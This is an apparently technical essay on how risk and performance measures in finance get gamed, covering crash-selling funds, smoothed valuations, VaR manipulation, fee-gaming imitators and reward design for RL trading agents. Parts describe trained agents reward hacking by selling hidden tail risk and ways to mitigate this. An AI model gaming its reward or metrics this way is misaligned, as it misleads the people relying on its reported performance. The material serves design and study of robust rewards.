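The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million with a fund of this kind. According to press reports that Goetzmann and colleagues cite, the fund, Integral Investment Management, boasted in 1998 of the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry. Its manager said the fund could guarantee 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets and would lose money only if the underlying stocks fell by more than 30%. It apparently achieved its high ratio partly by selling puts on US share indices.

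A manager can also game the Sharpe ratio by changing how much risk they take partway through the measurement period. Suppose past volatility is 15% and the best available strategy has a Sharpe ratio of 0.6. The formula in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* implies that a manager who has averaged 14% above the risk-free rate should now aim for only 8%, while one who has averaged 2% should take enough risk to expect 30%. If the average so far is negative, the manager should borrow as much as possible. An agent whose reward is the Sharpe ratio of a whole episode has the same incentive, so it also takes more risk after poor results.

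Goetzmann and colleagues also imagined analysts who always know which shares in an industry will beat the others. These analysts never have a losing year, but a fund that split its money equally between them would have had a yearly Sharpe ratio of only 4.26, because the size of the gains varies. The crash seller's monthly ratio of 7 in calm months is equivalent to about 24 a year. If an agent's backtest shows a yearly ratio above 4, hidden risk or a programming error is a more likely explanation than skill.

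### Capital Decimation Partners

Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, applied a simple option strategy to real market prices from 1992 to 1999 and called the imaginary fund Capital Decimation Partners. Each month, the fund sold puts on the S&P 500 with strikes about 7% below the index's current level and at most three months to expiry. It started with $10 million and sold about as many puts as the exchange's collateral rules allowed.

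| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Monthly volatility | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Yearly Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Losing months, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |

By the end of July 1998, the fund had lost money in only 2 of 79 months, and never more than 2.8% in either. It then lost 18.3% in August and 16.2% in September, a drawdown of 31.5%. It recovered the full loss within two months and finished the year up 87.3%.

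The fund was more volatile than the index, so a variance penalty would have reduced its score. But with monthly returns, the fund outscores the index at any penalty weight below about 11 (a risk aversion of 22), and few designers would choose a weight that high.

The fund's risk was much greater than even the bad months of 1998 suggest, because the index had no one-day fall between 1992 and 1999 comparable to the drop of about 20% on 19 October 1987. The fund's first trade was to sell 2,300 contracts, each covering 100 units of the index, at a strike of 360 when the index was at 387. If the index had then dropped by 20%, the contracts would have lost at least 10.5 million dollars, more than all the fund's capital.

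Real funds have earned similar returns. Jurek and Stafford (2013), in *The Cost of Capital for Alternative Investments*, found that simple strategies of selling index puts closely match both the risks and the pre-fee returns of broad hedge fund indices. Selling insurance is a legitimate business for anyone who knows the risk and holds enough capital, so this match doesn't make hedge fund managers frauds. *Option Strategies*, a paper on the profits and dangers of selling options, opens with a letter the hedge fund manager Victor Niederhoffer sent to investors after very large losses: "We were successful for a long time. This time we did not succeed".

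Banning options would not remove the problem. Lo's second imaginary fund used only stocks and borrowed money, and traded each stock to copy the returns of a sold put option. When one of its 500 stocks fell from 40.25 to 36.50 dollars in a week, the fund increased its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013. It sold most of them when the price recovered. An investor who saw every position would probably have taken this for ordinary bargain hunting. A trading agent could do the same if it can borrow money and buy more of a stock as its price falls.

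### Smoothed valuations

Buildings, private loans and unlisted companies seldom trade, so their owners have to estimate their value, and estimates tend to lag behind the market. Suppose a fund reports the average of its last three month-end valuations. If its assets drop from 100 to 80 and recover to 100 a month later, the reported value never goes below 93.3, so the fund reports a 6.7% drawdown instead of 20%. If true monthly returns are small and independent, averaging reduces reported volatility by about 42%. The average return stays the same, so the Sharpe ratio rises by about 73%.

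Averaging makes reported returns in neighbouring months correlated, because each month's true return is included in three reported ones. In this example, the correlation is two thirds. Getmansky, Lo and Makarov (2004) concluded in *An Econometric Model of Serial Correlation and Illiquidity in Hedge Fund Returns* that such correlations in hedge fund returns most likely come from holding assets that rarely trade. Their model estimates the amount of smoothing and corrects the Sharpe ratio for it. Among 908 funds, the amount of smoothing varied considerably with the type of strategy. A manager can benefit from smoothing without falsifying anything, by choosing assets that lack up-to-date prices.

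Investors still disagree about how much this matters in private equity. Clifford Asness, co-founder of the investment firm AQR, calls the practice "volatility laundering", arguing that private companies are exposed to much the same economic risks as listed ones. Defenders of private funds reply that share prices swing more than the value of the underlying businesses, and that an investor who can't sell for ten years has little reason to care about the swings. That defence is reasonable for an investor who is certain never to need the money early, but it doesn't justify comparing a private fund's reported volatility with a share index's, as a volatility penalty would.

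A trading agent's simulator may smooth prices in a similar way by carrying forward the last known price on days without trades, even though the agent doesn't value its own assets. The agent then has a reason to prefer assets with stale prices. A designer can reduce the distortion by measuring volatility over longer periods. In the example above, smoothing lowers yearly volatility by only about 4%.

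### Value-at-Risk limits

A bank's one-day Value-at-Risk (VaR) at the 99% level is the loss it should exceed on only one day in a hundred. International banking regulators adopted VaR in 1996 as a basis for the capital banks must hold against market losses. Daníelsson (2001), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, points out that VaR depends on a single point of the loss distribution, which makes it easy to manipulate with options.

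Suppose a bank loses more than 5 million dollars on 3% of days and more than 10 million on 1% of days, so its VaR is 10 million. It buys puts that reimburse any loss beyond 5 million. To pay for them, it sells three times as many puts that pay out on losses beyond 10 million. (If the probability of larger losses keeps shrinking at the same rate and the options trade at fair prices, the premiums cancel.) Every loss between 5 and 10 million now stops at 5 million, and the bank's VaR is halved. But a day that would have cost 20 million now costs 5 + 3 × 10 = 35 million, and the average loss on the worst 1% of days rises from 14.6 to 18.7 million. (Daníelsson's text has the bank sell a call at the lower level, but only a put produces the effect he describes.)

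A bank can also reduce its reported VaR by changing the model that calculates it. In Daníelsson's tests of a standard model that assumes normally distributed returns, losses exceeded VaR between 0.37 and 2.18 times as often as expected, depending on the asset and on how he estimated the model. For the S&P 500 alone, the range was 0.91 to 1.46. The data rarely show which model is right. Lo calculates that estimating a yearly probability of 5% with a standard error of one percentage point would take 475 years of observations.

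In January 2012, the JPMorgan office that invested the bank's spare deposits was over its value-at-risk (VaR) limit. That month the bank switched to a new VaR model, which cut the office's reported VaR by about half. This ended the breach and left room for larger positions in credit derivatives, which lost at least $6.2 billion. The bank later found calculation errors in the new model and went back to the old one. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described the episode in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

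VaR can fail even if no bank manipulates it. Daníelsson proposed a corollary to Goodhart's law: "A risk model breaks down when used for regulatory purposes." The models assume that using them does not affect market prices. In 1998, however, many banks used similar models and limits. When Russia's debt crisis pushed the volatility of some assets from 16 to 40, many of these banks exceeded their limits at the same time and sold the same assets. Their sales drove prices down further because buyers were scarce.

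The corollary matters little for one small agent, whose trades barely move prices, but much more if thousands of clients use copies of the same policy. A backtest replays prices from a market without those copies, so it can't show what happens when they all sell at once.

### Why pay schemes cannot screen out imitators

Managers can also game a contract that ignores risk measures and pays only for results. Foster and Young (2007) proved in *The Hedge Fund Game* that a manager without skill can imitate a skilled one well enough to earn a large share of the same fees. Suppose a skilled manager reliably turns each dollar into x dollars by the end of the year, after adjusting for interest (for example, x = 1.05). The imitator proceeds as follows.

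1. Choose an event with probability 1 − 1/x, here 4.8%, such as the share index ending the year above a certain level.
2. Sell contracts that each pay one dollar if the event happens. Their fair price is 1 − 1/x dollars.
3. Keep the client's money and the premiums in government bonds, so that the fund can always pay. A fund with w dollars can cover c contracts if c = w + (1 − 1/x) × c, which gives c = xw.
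4. If the event doesn't happen, the fund keeps all xw dollars, exactly what the skilled manager would have. If it does happen, the contracts take everything.

The good outcome has probability 1/x, so the average result is w dollars and the imitator has added nothing. Someone who fakes an extra 3% a year still has a 74% chance of getting through ten years without a crash, and someone who fakes 10% a year has a 62% chance of getting through five. More frequent reports don't help the client, because the imitator can fake a small daily gain just as easily.

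In Foster and Young's example, a fund manager called Oz starts with 100 million dollars and sells contracts on an event with a probability of 10%. Oz charges 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any return above the bond rate. Over five years, Oz can expect to earn more than 19 million dollars in fees and has a 59% chance of not being found out.

Delaying the fees until the end changes little. If the benchmark doubles over ten years and the fee is 20% of the final excess, a manager who fakes an extra 3% a year has a 74% chance of collecting $13.8 million from the same fund. Making managers invest their own money doesn't separate skilled managers from imitators either, because the imitator's stake keeps its value on average and the fees are extra.

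Penalties look more promising, but they are credible only if the manager deposits the money beforehand. A deposit is costly for skilled managers too, because they could have invested the money themselves. *The Tried-Stone Scheme and a Million-Dollar Bet* (Lagziel and Lehrer, 2016) illustrates the problem with a manager who always earns 5% and an imitator who either earns 5% or loses everything. Suppose each manages $100 million for a fee of 2% of the final value and forfeits a deposit if the fund loses money.

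The skilled manager expects a fee of $2.1 million and gives up the 5% that the deposit could have earned. The imitator expects a fee of $2 million and has a 4.8% chance of losing the deposit. Both break even at a deposit of $42 million, so a deposit large enough to deter the imitator also deters the skilled manager.

The published version, *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010), gives exact bounds on the fees that imitators can capture. These fees remain substantial even with postponed bonuses, clawbacks (taking back bonuses after later losses) and outright penalties. According to the paper, clawbacks and postponed bonuses will not end the gaming unless clients can also see the managers' positions and strategies. Lo's second fund suggests that even seeing these isn't enough without careful analysis of how the positions would respond to a crash.

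The result assumes that managers care only about their average earnings, but a manager who fears losing a large deposit might stay away. Lagziel and Lehrer also found a way around the result for managers who compete. Their scheme pools the deposits and uses those of the worse performers to compensate the better ones, so a skilled manager no longer loses by locking up money. It works only if no manager can more than double the money in a single period, and they present it as a theoretical possibility rather than a recommendation.

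### What carries over to a trained policy

Oz intends to deceive, while a learning algorithm only selects policies that score well, but this difference matters less to the client than one might expect. Foster and Young note that con artists and unskilled managers who sincerely believe in their own ability both harm investors, because the same risky strategies bring both groups the highest expected fees. Training can reach such a strategy without a plan, through a series of small improvements. In the example from Goetzmann and colleagues, selling a few options raises the Sharpe ratio a little and selling more raises it further.

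An agent's incentives can differ from Oz's, however. Oz profits because fees never fall below zero, while the client bears the losses. An agent rewarded with the full profit or loss, in a simulator where crashes occur at a realistic rate, gains nothing on average from selling insurance at a fair price. Designers can accidentally recreate Oz's position by putting a floor on the reward, such as the −1 an hour in Saidd's experiment, which limits how much of a large loss the agent bears. Training on a history without a crash has a similar effect, because the agent never experiences the loss. If insurance sells for more than its fair price, as index puts often do, the agent can gain even without these mistakes, because volatility penalties and most drawdown penalties give too little weight to the rare loss.

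Picking the best of several policies also rewards luck. Lo considers funds with no skill, whose measured performance ratios vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best of 5 such funds has a ratio of 1.16, and the best of 30 has a ratio of 2.04. A designer who trains 30 agents and keeps the one with the best backtest will overestimate its performance for the same reason. If some of the 30 sell insurance against crashes, they will rank near the top when the test period is calm.

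Much of what restrains human managers, such as fear of prison, loss of reputation or loss of a deposit, has no effect on a policy because it doesn't think about its future. Contracts designed to deter imitators don't help either, because a policy doesn't choose whether to take the job. But a designer can inspect a policy in ways that investors can't inspect a manager who keeps trading methods secret. Oz's investors could see only the returns from the years that actually happened, while a designer can run a copy of the policy through the prices of October 1987 and look at every trade it makes.

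## Choosing a risk measure that survives being optimised

A designer who wants an agent to avoid rare, very large losses can measure the worst outcomes directly with Value-at-Risk (VaR) or Expected Shortfall (ES). The 99% VaR is the loss at which the worst 1% of cases begin, and the 99% ES is the average loss in those cases.

Statisticians have often preferred VaR to ES because a few extreme data points barely affect VaR but can change ES a great deal. That comparison applies both measures to the same portfolio, whereas an agent chooses its portfolio after the designer has chosen the measure. Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2019), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, showed that ES is the more robust measure in that case.

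### Robustness against optimisation

Suppose an agent can trade any contract at its fair price, and its only aim is a low 99% VaR. It picks an event with exactly a 1% probability and sells a contract that pays $100 if the event happens. The fair price is $1, so the agent gains $1 with 99% probability and loses $99 otherwise. Its VaR is −$1, which means a gain. If it sells a million contracts, its VaR is −$1 million. No position is optimal, because selling more contracts always improves the score.

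If the event's true probability is 1.01% instead of 1%, the VaR of a single contract changes from a gain of 1 dollar to a loss of 99 dollars. With a million contracts, a model error of 0.01 percentage points leaves a loss of 99 million dollars out of the VaR.

Embrechts and colleagues define robustness in terms of this kind of gap. Let X be the designer's model of the market, ρ a risk measure, and g_X a position that minimises ρ under the model. The designer believes that the risk is ρ(g_X(X)). If the market actually follows Z, the risk is ρ(g_X(Z)), because the agent still holds the position it chose for X. The measure is robust at X if, for at least one optimal position g_X,

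ρ(g_X(Y)) → ρ(g_X(X)) as Y → X

A small error in the model then causes only a small error in the reported risk.

VaR fails this test even if the agent's losses have a maximum. Here the agent has to raise a given sum by taking on risk at market prices. The position with the lowest 99% VaR takes the maximum loss in the outcomes where protection sells for the most, which have a total probability of 1%. It loses a small fixed amount in all others. To prove that VaR is not robust, Embrechts and colleagues shift the model slightly so that a few more outcomes fall into the first set. This raises the probability of the maximum loss above 1%, and VaR jumps from the small loss to the maximum, however small the shift.

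ES has no such jump because it averages over the whole tail. For the single contract above, raising the event's probability from 1% to 1.01% raises the 95% ES from 19.0 to 19.2 dollars. Embrechts and colleagues prove that ES is robust in the same problems under fairly mild conditions. *Goodhart's Law and Risk Optimization* (Wang, 2021) extends the result to expected utility and several families of convex risk measures, under which a mix of two positions is never riskier than the weighted average of their separate risks.

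A robust measure gives a roughly correct figure for the risk, but the position that minimises it can still be dangerous. When losses have a maximum, the position that minimises ES looks much like the one that minimises VaR, with large losses in a few outcomes, although ES, unlike VaR, includes those losses. If positions are unlimited, an agent that minimises ES may sell unlimited insurance. This happens at the 95% level if insurance against some event sells for more than 20 times its fair price, and at the 99% level if it sells for more than 100 times.

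ES also requires losses to have a finite average, which they don't have in some models of operational and climate risk. Embrechts and colleagues also tried to fix VaR by minimising the highest VaR under any model within a small distance of X. In the one case they could solve, this made VaR robust, but the optimal position still carried a small probability of a large loss.

Wang gives the Swiss bank UBS as a real example of such a position. Its risk systems treated top-rated bundles of debt as almost riskless, although the bundles paid more than safe assets. UBS increased its holdings of them more than tenfold between February 2006 and September 2007.

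### How a VaR limit can enlarge the worst losses

VaR seems safer as a limit on an agent that is already risk-averse than as the objective. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) studies a risk-averse investor who maximises the expected utility of final wealth under such a limit. The probability that wealth ends below a floor, such as 90% of its starting value, must be at most 1%.

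In good markets, the best plan resembles what the investor would do without the limit. In moderately bad markets, the investor ends exactly at the floor, as if insured. In the worst 1% of outcomes, the investor has no insurance. The limit restricts how often wealth ends below the floor but not how far below, so the investor saves money by leaving the worst outcomes uninsured, since they cost the most to insure.

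Insuring against the moderately bad outcomes also costs money, so the investor has less in the worst ones than without a limit. For the parameters that Basak and Shapiro tried, losses in the worst outcomes were 1% to 10% larger than without a limit. The increase is modest, but regulators introduced such limits to reduce these losses.

The limit can also encourage gambling along the way. If the market has fallen and the investor may soon end up in the uninsured region, they put a larger fraction of their wealth in shares than an investor without a limit would. A market recovery would then bring them back to the floor.

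Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the expected size of the shortfall below the floor, valued at market prices, instead of the probability of a shortfall. The investor then partly insures even the worst outcomes and never puts a larger fraction of wealth in shares than an investor without a limit. In one comparison, for an investor with logarithmic utility and a three-month horizon, losses in the worst outcomes were 1.9 times as large under a 5% VaR limit as under an expected-loss limit of 1% of starting wealth. With a one-year horizon, they were five times as large. These ratios depend on how strict the two limits are, though Basak and Shapiro chose settings with total expected losses of a similar order.

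Prices in their model never jump. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options*, added jumps and found that the investor moved towards insuring all outcomes, which reduced the problem.

### ES and the crash seller

ES accounts for the size of the worst losses, but the designer has to choose how much of the tail to average over. The table compares the ordinary assets (A) and the crash seller (B) from the section on volatility. All figures are monthly losses, calculated from the true odds.

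| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 99% VaR | 6.5% | −0.7% (a gain) |
| 95% ES | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| 97.5% ES | 6.5% | 2.9% |
| 99% ES | 7.5% | 8.4% |
| 99.9% ES | 9.6% | 90% |

At the 95% level, B looks five times safer than A. The worst 5% of B's months are the 0.1% of all months in which it loses 90% and another 4.9% in which it gains 0.7%. Its ES is therefore (0.1 × 90 − 4.9 × 0.7) / 5, or 1.1%. The average includes 49 good months for every crash. At the 99% level it includes only nine, and B looks slightly riskier than A. B still looks safer at the 97.5% level, which banking regulators adopted when they replaced 99% VaR with ES.

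Choosing 99% after seeing this table solves the problem only for this crash seller. If the probability of a crash falls from 0.1% to 0.02%, B's 99% ES drops to 1.1%. An agent that can choose which insurance to sell can find events rare enough to have little effect on ES at any level the designer picks.

The penalty weight also matters. Suppose the reward is the average return minus a weight times the 99% ES. Because B has the higher average return, A scores better only if the weight is above about 0.125. With the 95% ES, A never scores better than B, whatever the weight. Average return and ES both grow in proportion to the position, so with the 95% ES and a weight between 0.1 and 0.5, the agent buys no ordinary assets and sells as much crash insurance as the rules allow.

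Measuring ES over a longer period reduces the dilution. Over a year, the probability of a crash is 1.2%, and A and B have almost the same 95% ES, about 15%. But the agent then receives only one measurement a year.

### The manipulation-proof performance measure

A designer can avoid choosing a tail by going back to utility. Ingersoll, Welch and colleagues (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, looked for a score that a fund manager can't expect to raise without real information or skill. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, sets out their conditions:

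- the measure gives each fund a single score;
- the score depends on percentage returns, not on the size of the fund;
- a manager without information can't expect to raise the score by departing from the benchmark, but an informed manager can;
- the score is consistent with the standard conditions for market equilibrium.

These conditions largely determine the formula. The score has to rise with returns, so that it rewards genuine profits. It has to be concave, so that borrowing more or adding unrewarded risk doesn't raise it. It has to treat each period separately, so that a manager gains nothing by changing the fund's risk after a lucky start, which works with the Sharpe ratio. Consistency with market equilibrium makes each period's contribution a power of its return. The result is

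Θ = 1/((1 − a) × Δt) × ln( average of [(1 + r)/(1 + f)]^(1 − a) )

where r is the fund's return in a period, f the risk-free return, Δt the length of the period in years, and *a* the coefficient of relative risk aversion.

The formula is built from power utility, which assigns the value x^(1 − a)/(1 − a) to a growth factor x. It averages the powers x^(1 − a) over the record, then uses the logarithm and the factor 1/(1 − a) to convert the average into a return. Θ is therefore the certainty equivalent of a typical period, written as a yearly rate above cash. With *a* = 2, power utility ranks gambles exactly as the utility 1 − 1/x does.

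Ingersoll and colleagues used values of *a* from 2 to 4. A designer can also choose *a* so that someone without information does best by holding the benchmark. For the share fund in the section on volatility, this makes *a* about 2.5.

When Θ is calculated from the true odds, it correctly ranks the crash seller below cash at *a* = 2. On a sample without a crash, the crash seller's Θ is 0.7% a month at any value of *a* (if cash earns nothing), while the ordinary assets would score about 0.4% at *a* = 2. A single crash in a five-year sample would lower the crash seller's Θ to −13.4% a month. No statistic of past returns, however sound its formula, can reflect a loss that is absent from the data. The guarantee against manipulation applies only to the expected score, and most individual records of a crash seller will still look excellent.

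*Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* finds that even when the data contain some tail risk, Θ penalises it only mildly if volatility or the chosen risk aversion is low.

Comparing Θ at two levels of risk aversion can at least reveal a suspiciously smooth record. Rácz also describes the "doubt ratio", which divides Θ at *a* = 2 by the amount Θ falls when *a* rises to 3, then adds 2. The ratio is about 11 for the ordinary assets. It is infinite for the crash seller in a calm sample, because Θ doesn't fall. Rácz cites a study of 1,710 hedge funds in which 34 had ratios above 150, and other statistical tests flagged about 80% of those 34 as suspicious.

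An agent can also learn from this measure directly. If returns are independent from month to month, the designer can use the power utility of each month's growth as the reward. With *a* = 2, the crash seller's reward is 0.007 in an ordinary month and −9 in a crash. This penalty gives crashes the right weight for the client's preferences, but the reward is hard to learn from because such a large penalty comes so rarely.

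### Why agents struggle to learn from ES

ES causes a different training problem. The standard method runs a batch of episodes and adjusts the policy to improve only the worst of them, so at the 95% level it discards 95% of the agent's experience. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) found in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that the agent may therefore never learn from its successes, which they call "blindness to success".

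Their example is a maze in which the agent earns 16 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. The shortest path crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and takes an average of 32 points. A longer path avoids the guard. The short path has the higher average reward, but the long path has the better 95% ES. The standard method learned neither path. Early in training, the worst 5% of episodes are those in which the agent meets the guard or never reaches the goal. Episodes in which the agent happens to take the long path are among the better ones, so the method discards them.

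Learning can stop completely. In one run, 90% of episodes reached neither the goal nor the guard and all ended with the same low score. The method weights each of the worst episodes by the difference between its score and the cut-off for the worst 5%. When all the scores at the bottom are identical, every difference is zero and the policy doesn't change. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the chance of escaping is at most

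n × e^(−2N(β − α)²)

where n is the number of updates, N the number of episodes per update, α the fraction of episodes the method keeps, and β the fraction with the same worst score. With a million updates of 400 episodes each, α = 5% and β = 25%, the chance is less than one in ten million.

A trading simulator could easily create the same trap if it ended an episode as soon as the account had lost 20% and recorded a loss of exactly 20%. If a quarter of early episodes ended this way, an agent trained on the 95% ES would get no information about how to avoid these losses. A floor on the reward would have the same effect.

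Greenberg and colleagues make two changes. First, training starts with all episodes and gradually narrows to the worst ones, so the agent learns from successful episodes early on. Second, the simulator generates difficult conditions more often than they occur in reality, and the method gives those episodes less weight to compensate. With these changes, the agent learned the long path in the maze. In a driving task, it kept a safe distance from the car ahead, whereas an agent trained on average reward had an accident and the standard ES agent stayed unnecessarily far back.

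Generating more difficult conditions would be especially useful against crash selling. In a batch of 400 one-year episodes, the crash seller would experience a crash in only about five. A simulator could include a crash in a quarter of the episodes and give those episodes less weight to correct for their higher frequency. The designer still has to estimate the true probability of a crash, and if the estimate is too low, the agent will not be cautious enough.

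### Plans that change midway

An agent may also have reason to abandon a plan that minimised ES at the start. Suppose a $100,000 account has a 10% chance of losing $20,000 by July and otherwise keeps its value. In July, the agent can take a bet that wins $16,000 or loses $15,000 with equal odds. The reward is the average profit minus a fraction of the 90% ES, both calculated for the whole year.

In January, the best plan is to take the bet if the account is still intact in July. Losing it would leave 85,000 dollars, more than the 80,000 left in the worst 10% of outcomes, so the bet raises the average profit and leaves ES unchanged. If the agent recalculates in July for the rest of the year, the bet raises ES from zero to 15,000 dollars for an average gain of 500, and the agent refuses it at any weight on ES above 1/30. The client with utility 1 − 1/x would also refuse the bet, and would pay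 about 1,900 dollars to avoid it.

An agent that follows the January plan needs to know how much it has already gained or lost, because that can determine whether a bet falls inside the worst 10%. *Return Capping* (2025) therefore adds the sum of past rewards to what the agent observes. This allows the agent to carry out the plan, but the client may still reject the plan in July. Expected utility of final wealth avoids the conflict, since the value of a July bet doesn't depend on what might have happened before July.

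*Return Capping* also addresses the waste of good episodes. It keeps them in the batch but counts any total reward above a cap as equal to the cap. With the right cap, the best policy is the same as for the original ES objective. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) instead adds VaR to the objective (CVaR is another name for ES). ES is the average of VaR over all levels in the tail, and the agent can estimate VaR step by step from all its experience. The combined method learned cautious policies in some tasks where other methods failed, though it is not yet known whether it always converges. Bringing VaR back is also risky because the crash seller's 99% VaR is a gain, so a designer who uses this method should check the final policy's ES separately.

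### Training against the worst plausible reward

All these methods assume that the designer has chosen the right measure. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume instead that the reward is wrong in some unknown way. They start from the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, in which the proxy has a correlation r with the true reward in the situations that a reference policy visits. They consider every reward function that has this correlation with the proxy and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst one.

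The worst reward has a simple form. Any candidate for the true reward consists of a part proportional to the proxy and a remainder unrelated to it. The agent does worst if the remainder is lowest in the situations that it visits more often than the reference policy does. Its improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations of the true reward, is then at least

r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

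where P is the improvement in proxy reward, also in standard deviations, and χ² measures how much the two policies' visit counts differ. Suppose r is 0.7 and the agent raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1.5, the true reward improves by at least 0.2. If the agent has to change its behaviour more to get the same proxy gain, so that χ² is 3, the true reward may fall by 0.3.

In situations that the reference policy never visits, nothing restricts the true reward, so the worst case is unlimited. This could defend against crash selling. If the reference policy holds an index fund and never sells options, the worst-case objective rules out selling them, even if the training data contain no crash. However, the agent has to estimate visit counts with a neural network, and agents trained with an earlier method that penalises distance from the reference policy still entered unvisited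 situations. Liu and colleagues found that the earlier method's network was undertrained, and that training it more thoroughly greatly reduced the problem.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a tomato-watering game and a language model trained on human preferences. It did better than the earlier method under the worst-case reward and remained competitive under the true one. None of these tasks involves investment. The designer also has to choose the correlation r, and there is no principled way to do so. Liu and colleagues trained with several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The value they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. For a trading agent, a correlation estimated from years without a crash would probably be too high.

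Preparing for every possible reward can also make an agent too cautious. A second version is limited to rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and it shows which weights would hurt the policy most. It lost some of its advantage when the true reward included features missing from training. A trading version might use profit, volatility and drawdown as the features. In a history without a crash, the crash seller is better than ordinary assets on all three, so it would score higher than they do under any positive weights.

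## Setting a limit in place of a penalty weight

Every penalised reward needs a weight. Few clients could say how much profit they would give up to avoid one percentage point of drawdown, but many could say they don't want a drawdown of more than 10%. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer enter that limit directly and uses the training algorithm to find the weight.

### Constrained decision processes

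Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second number at each step, the cost, and a limit d on its expected total. The agent's task is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect and J_C(π) is its expected total cost. A policy that exceeds the limit is not a solution, however much it earns.

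Maximum drawdown fits this form if the cost at each step is the rise, if any, in the largest drawdown so far, because these rises add up to the episode's maximum drawdown. With d = 10%, the agent has to earn as much as it can while keeping its average maximum drawdown across episodes at or below 10%.

### Training with a Lagrange multiplier

The most common training methods still subtract a penalty, but they adjust its weight during training. This adjustable weight λ is the Lagrange multiplier. It appears in an expression called the Lagrangian:

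L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

Training then proceeds as follows.

1. Start with λ = 0, so that the agent trains on profit alone.
2. Train the policy for a while on the reward minus λ times the cost.
3. Run the policy for some episodes and measure its average cost.
4. Replace λ with λ + η × (average cost − d), or with zero if the result is negative. Here η is a small step size.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the policy and λ have settled.

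While the policy breaks the limit, λ rises and the agent has more reason to get back within it. Once the policy is within the limit, λ falls and the agent can concentrate on profit again. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) changes λ much more slowly than the policy, so that the policy has time to respond to each new weight. It proves that training then converges to a policy within the limit, provided that any policy that breaks the limit can be brought closer to it by a small change.

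The designer now specifies "drawdown at most 10%" instead of guessing a penalty weight. The designer must still choose the step size η, but it affects how quickly training reaches the limit, not the limit itself. Units also matter less. The effect of a weight on volatility depends on whether the code measures volatility daily or yearly, but a limit of 10% on yearly volatility means the same thing whatever the scale of the reward.

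### Three policies and a limit of 10

Suppose an agent can follow one of three policies for a year. The table gives each policy's return and maximum drawdown in per cent, and its score (return minus λ times drawdown) at three values of the penalty weight λ.

| Policy | Return | Drawdown | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 0.6 | Score at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
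| Moderate | 4 | 10 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Aggressive | 12 | 20 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The moderate policy beats cash only if λ is below 0.4, and beats the aggressive policy only if λ is above 0.8, so the agent doesn't choose it at any fixed weight. As λ rises past 0.6, the agent switches directly from the aggressive policy to cash.

A limit of 10 on average drawdown rules out the aggressive policy, leaving the moderate policy, which returns 4, and cash, which returns 0. The moderate policy is therefore best if the agent must pick one of the three. If it can toss a coin at the start of each year to choose between cash and the aggressive policy, its average return is 6 and its average drawdown is 10. The coin toss satisfies the limit and earns more than the moderate policy, so it is the correct solution to the constrained problem, even though half the years have a drawdown of 20.

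Random choices like this are normal in constrained problems. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) points out that a constrained decision process often has no best policy that avoids randomising, although an ordinary one always does. Even when the policy doesn't randomise, a limit on the average permits many bad runs. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2021) puts the probability of a violation under such limits at very roughly 50%, and calls this inadequate for safety-critical engineering.

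A designer who cares about individual years can limit something other than the average. The table shows the best choice under four limits, with random mixes allowed.

| Limit | Best choice | Average return | Years with a drawdown of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drawdown at most 10 | Half cash, half aggressive | 6 | 50% |
| Drawdown above 10 in at most 5% of years | 95% moderate, 5% aggressive | 4.4 | 5% |
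| Average of the worst 5% of drawdowns at most 10 | Moderate | 4 | None |
| Drawdown never above 10 | Moderate | 4 | None |

Peng and colleagues use the second kind, a chance constraint. The agent here fully exploits that kind of constraint by gambling in one year out of twenty. The third kind is a limit on Expected Shortfall. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts risk measures in both the objective and the constraint.

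### When a weight and a limit give the same policy

A fixed weight can lead an agent to the same choice as a limit if each extra unit of risk brings less extra return than the one before. This condition holds for the share fund in the section on volatility, because its return grows with the square root of variance. With a weight of 2 on variance, the agent held 62.5% in shares, and its portfolio had a yearly volatility of 10%. An agent that maximises return with volatility limited to 10% also holds 62.5% in shares.

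Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), who argue for constraints over fixed penalties in *Position*, state that if the problem is convex, the solution under the limit also maximises the penalised score at some weight. That weight is the value of the Lagrange multiplier at the solution, which the designer still has to find. In finance, *Dynamic Portfolio Optimization under CVaR Constraints* (Hu, Pesenti and Shi, 2026) proves a similar link for a limit on the Expected Shortfall of an investor's final loss, for a broad class of convex objectives. The paper's algorithm searches for the right multiplier and solves an unconstrained problem at each step.

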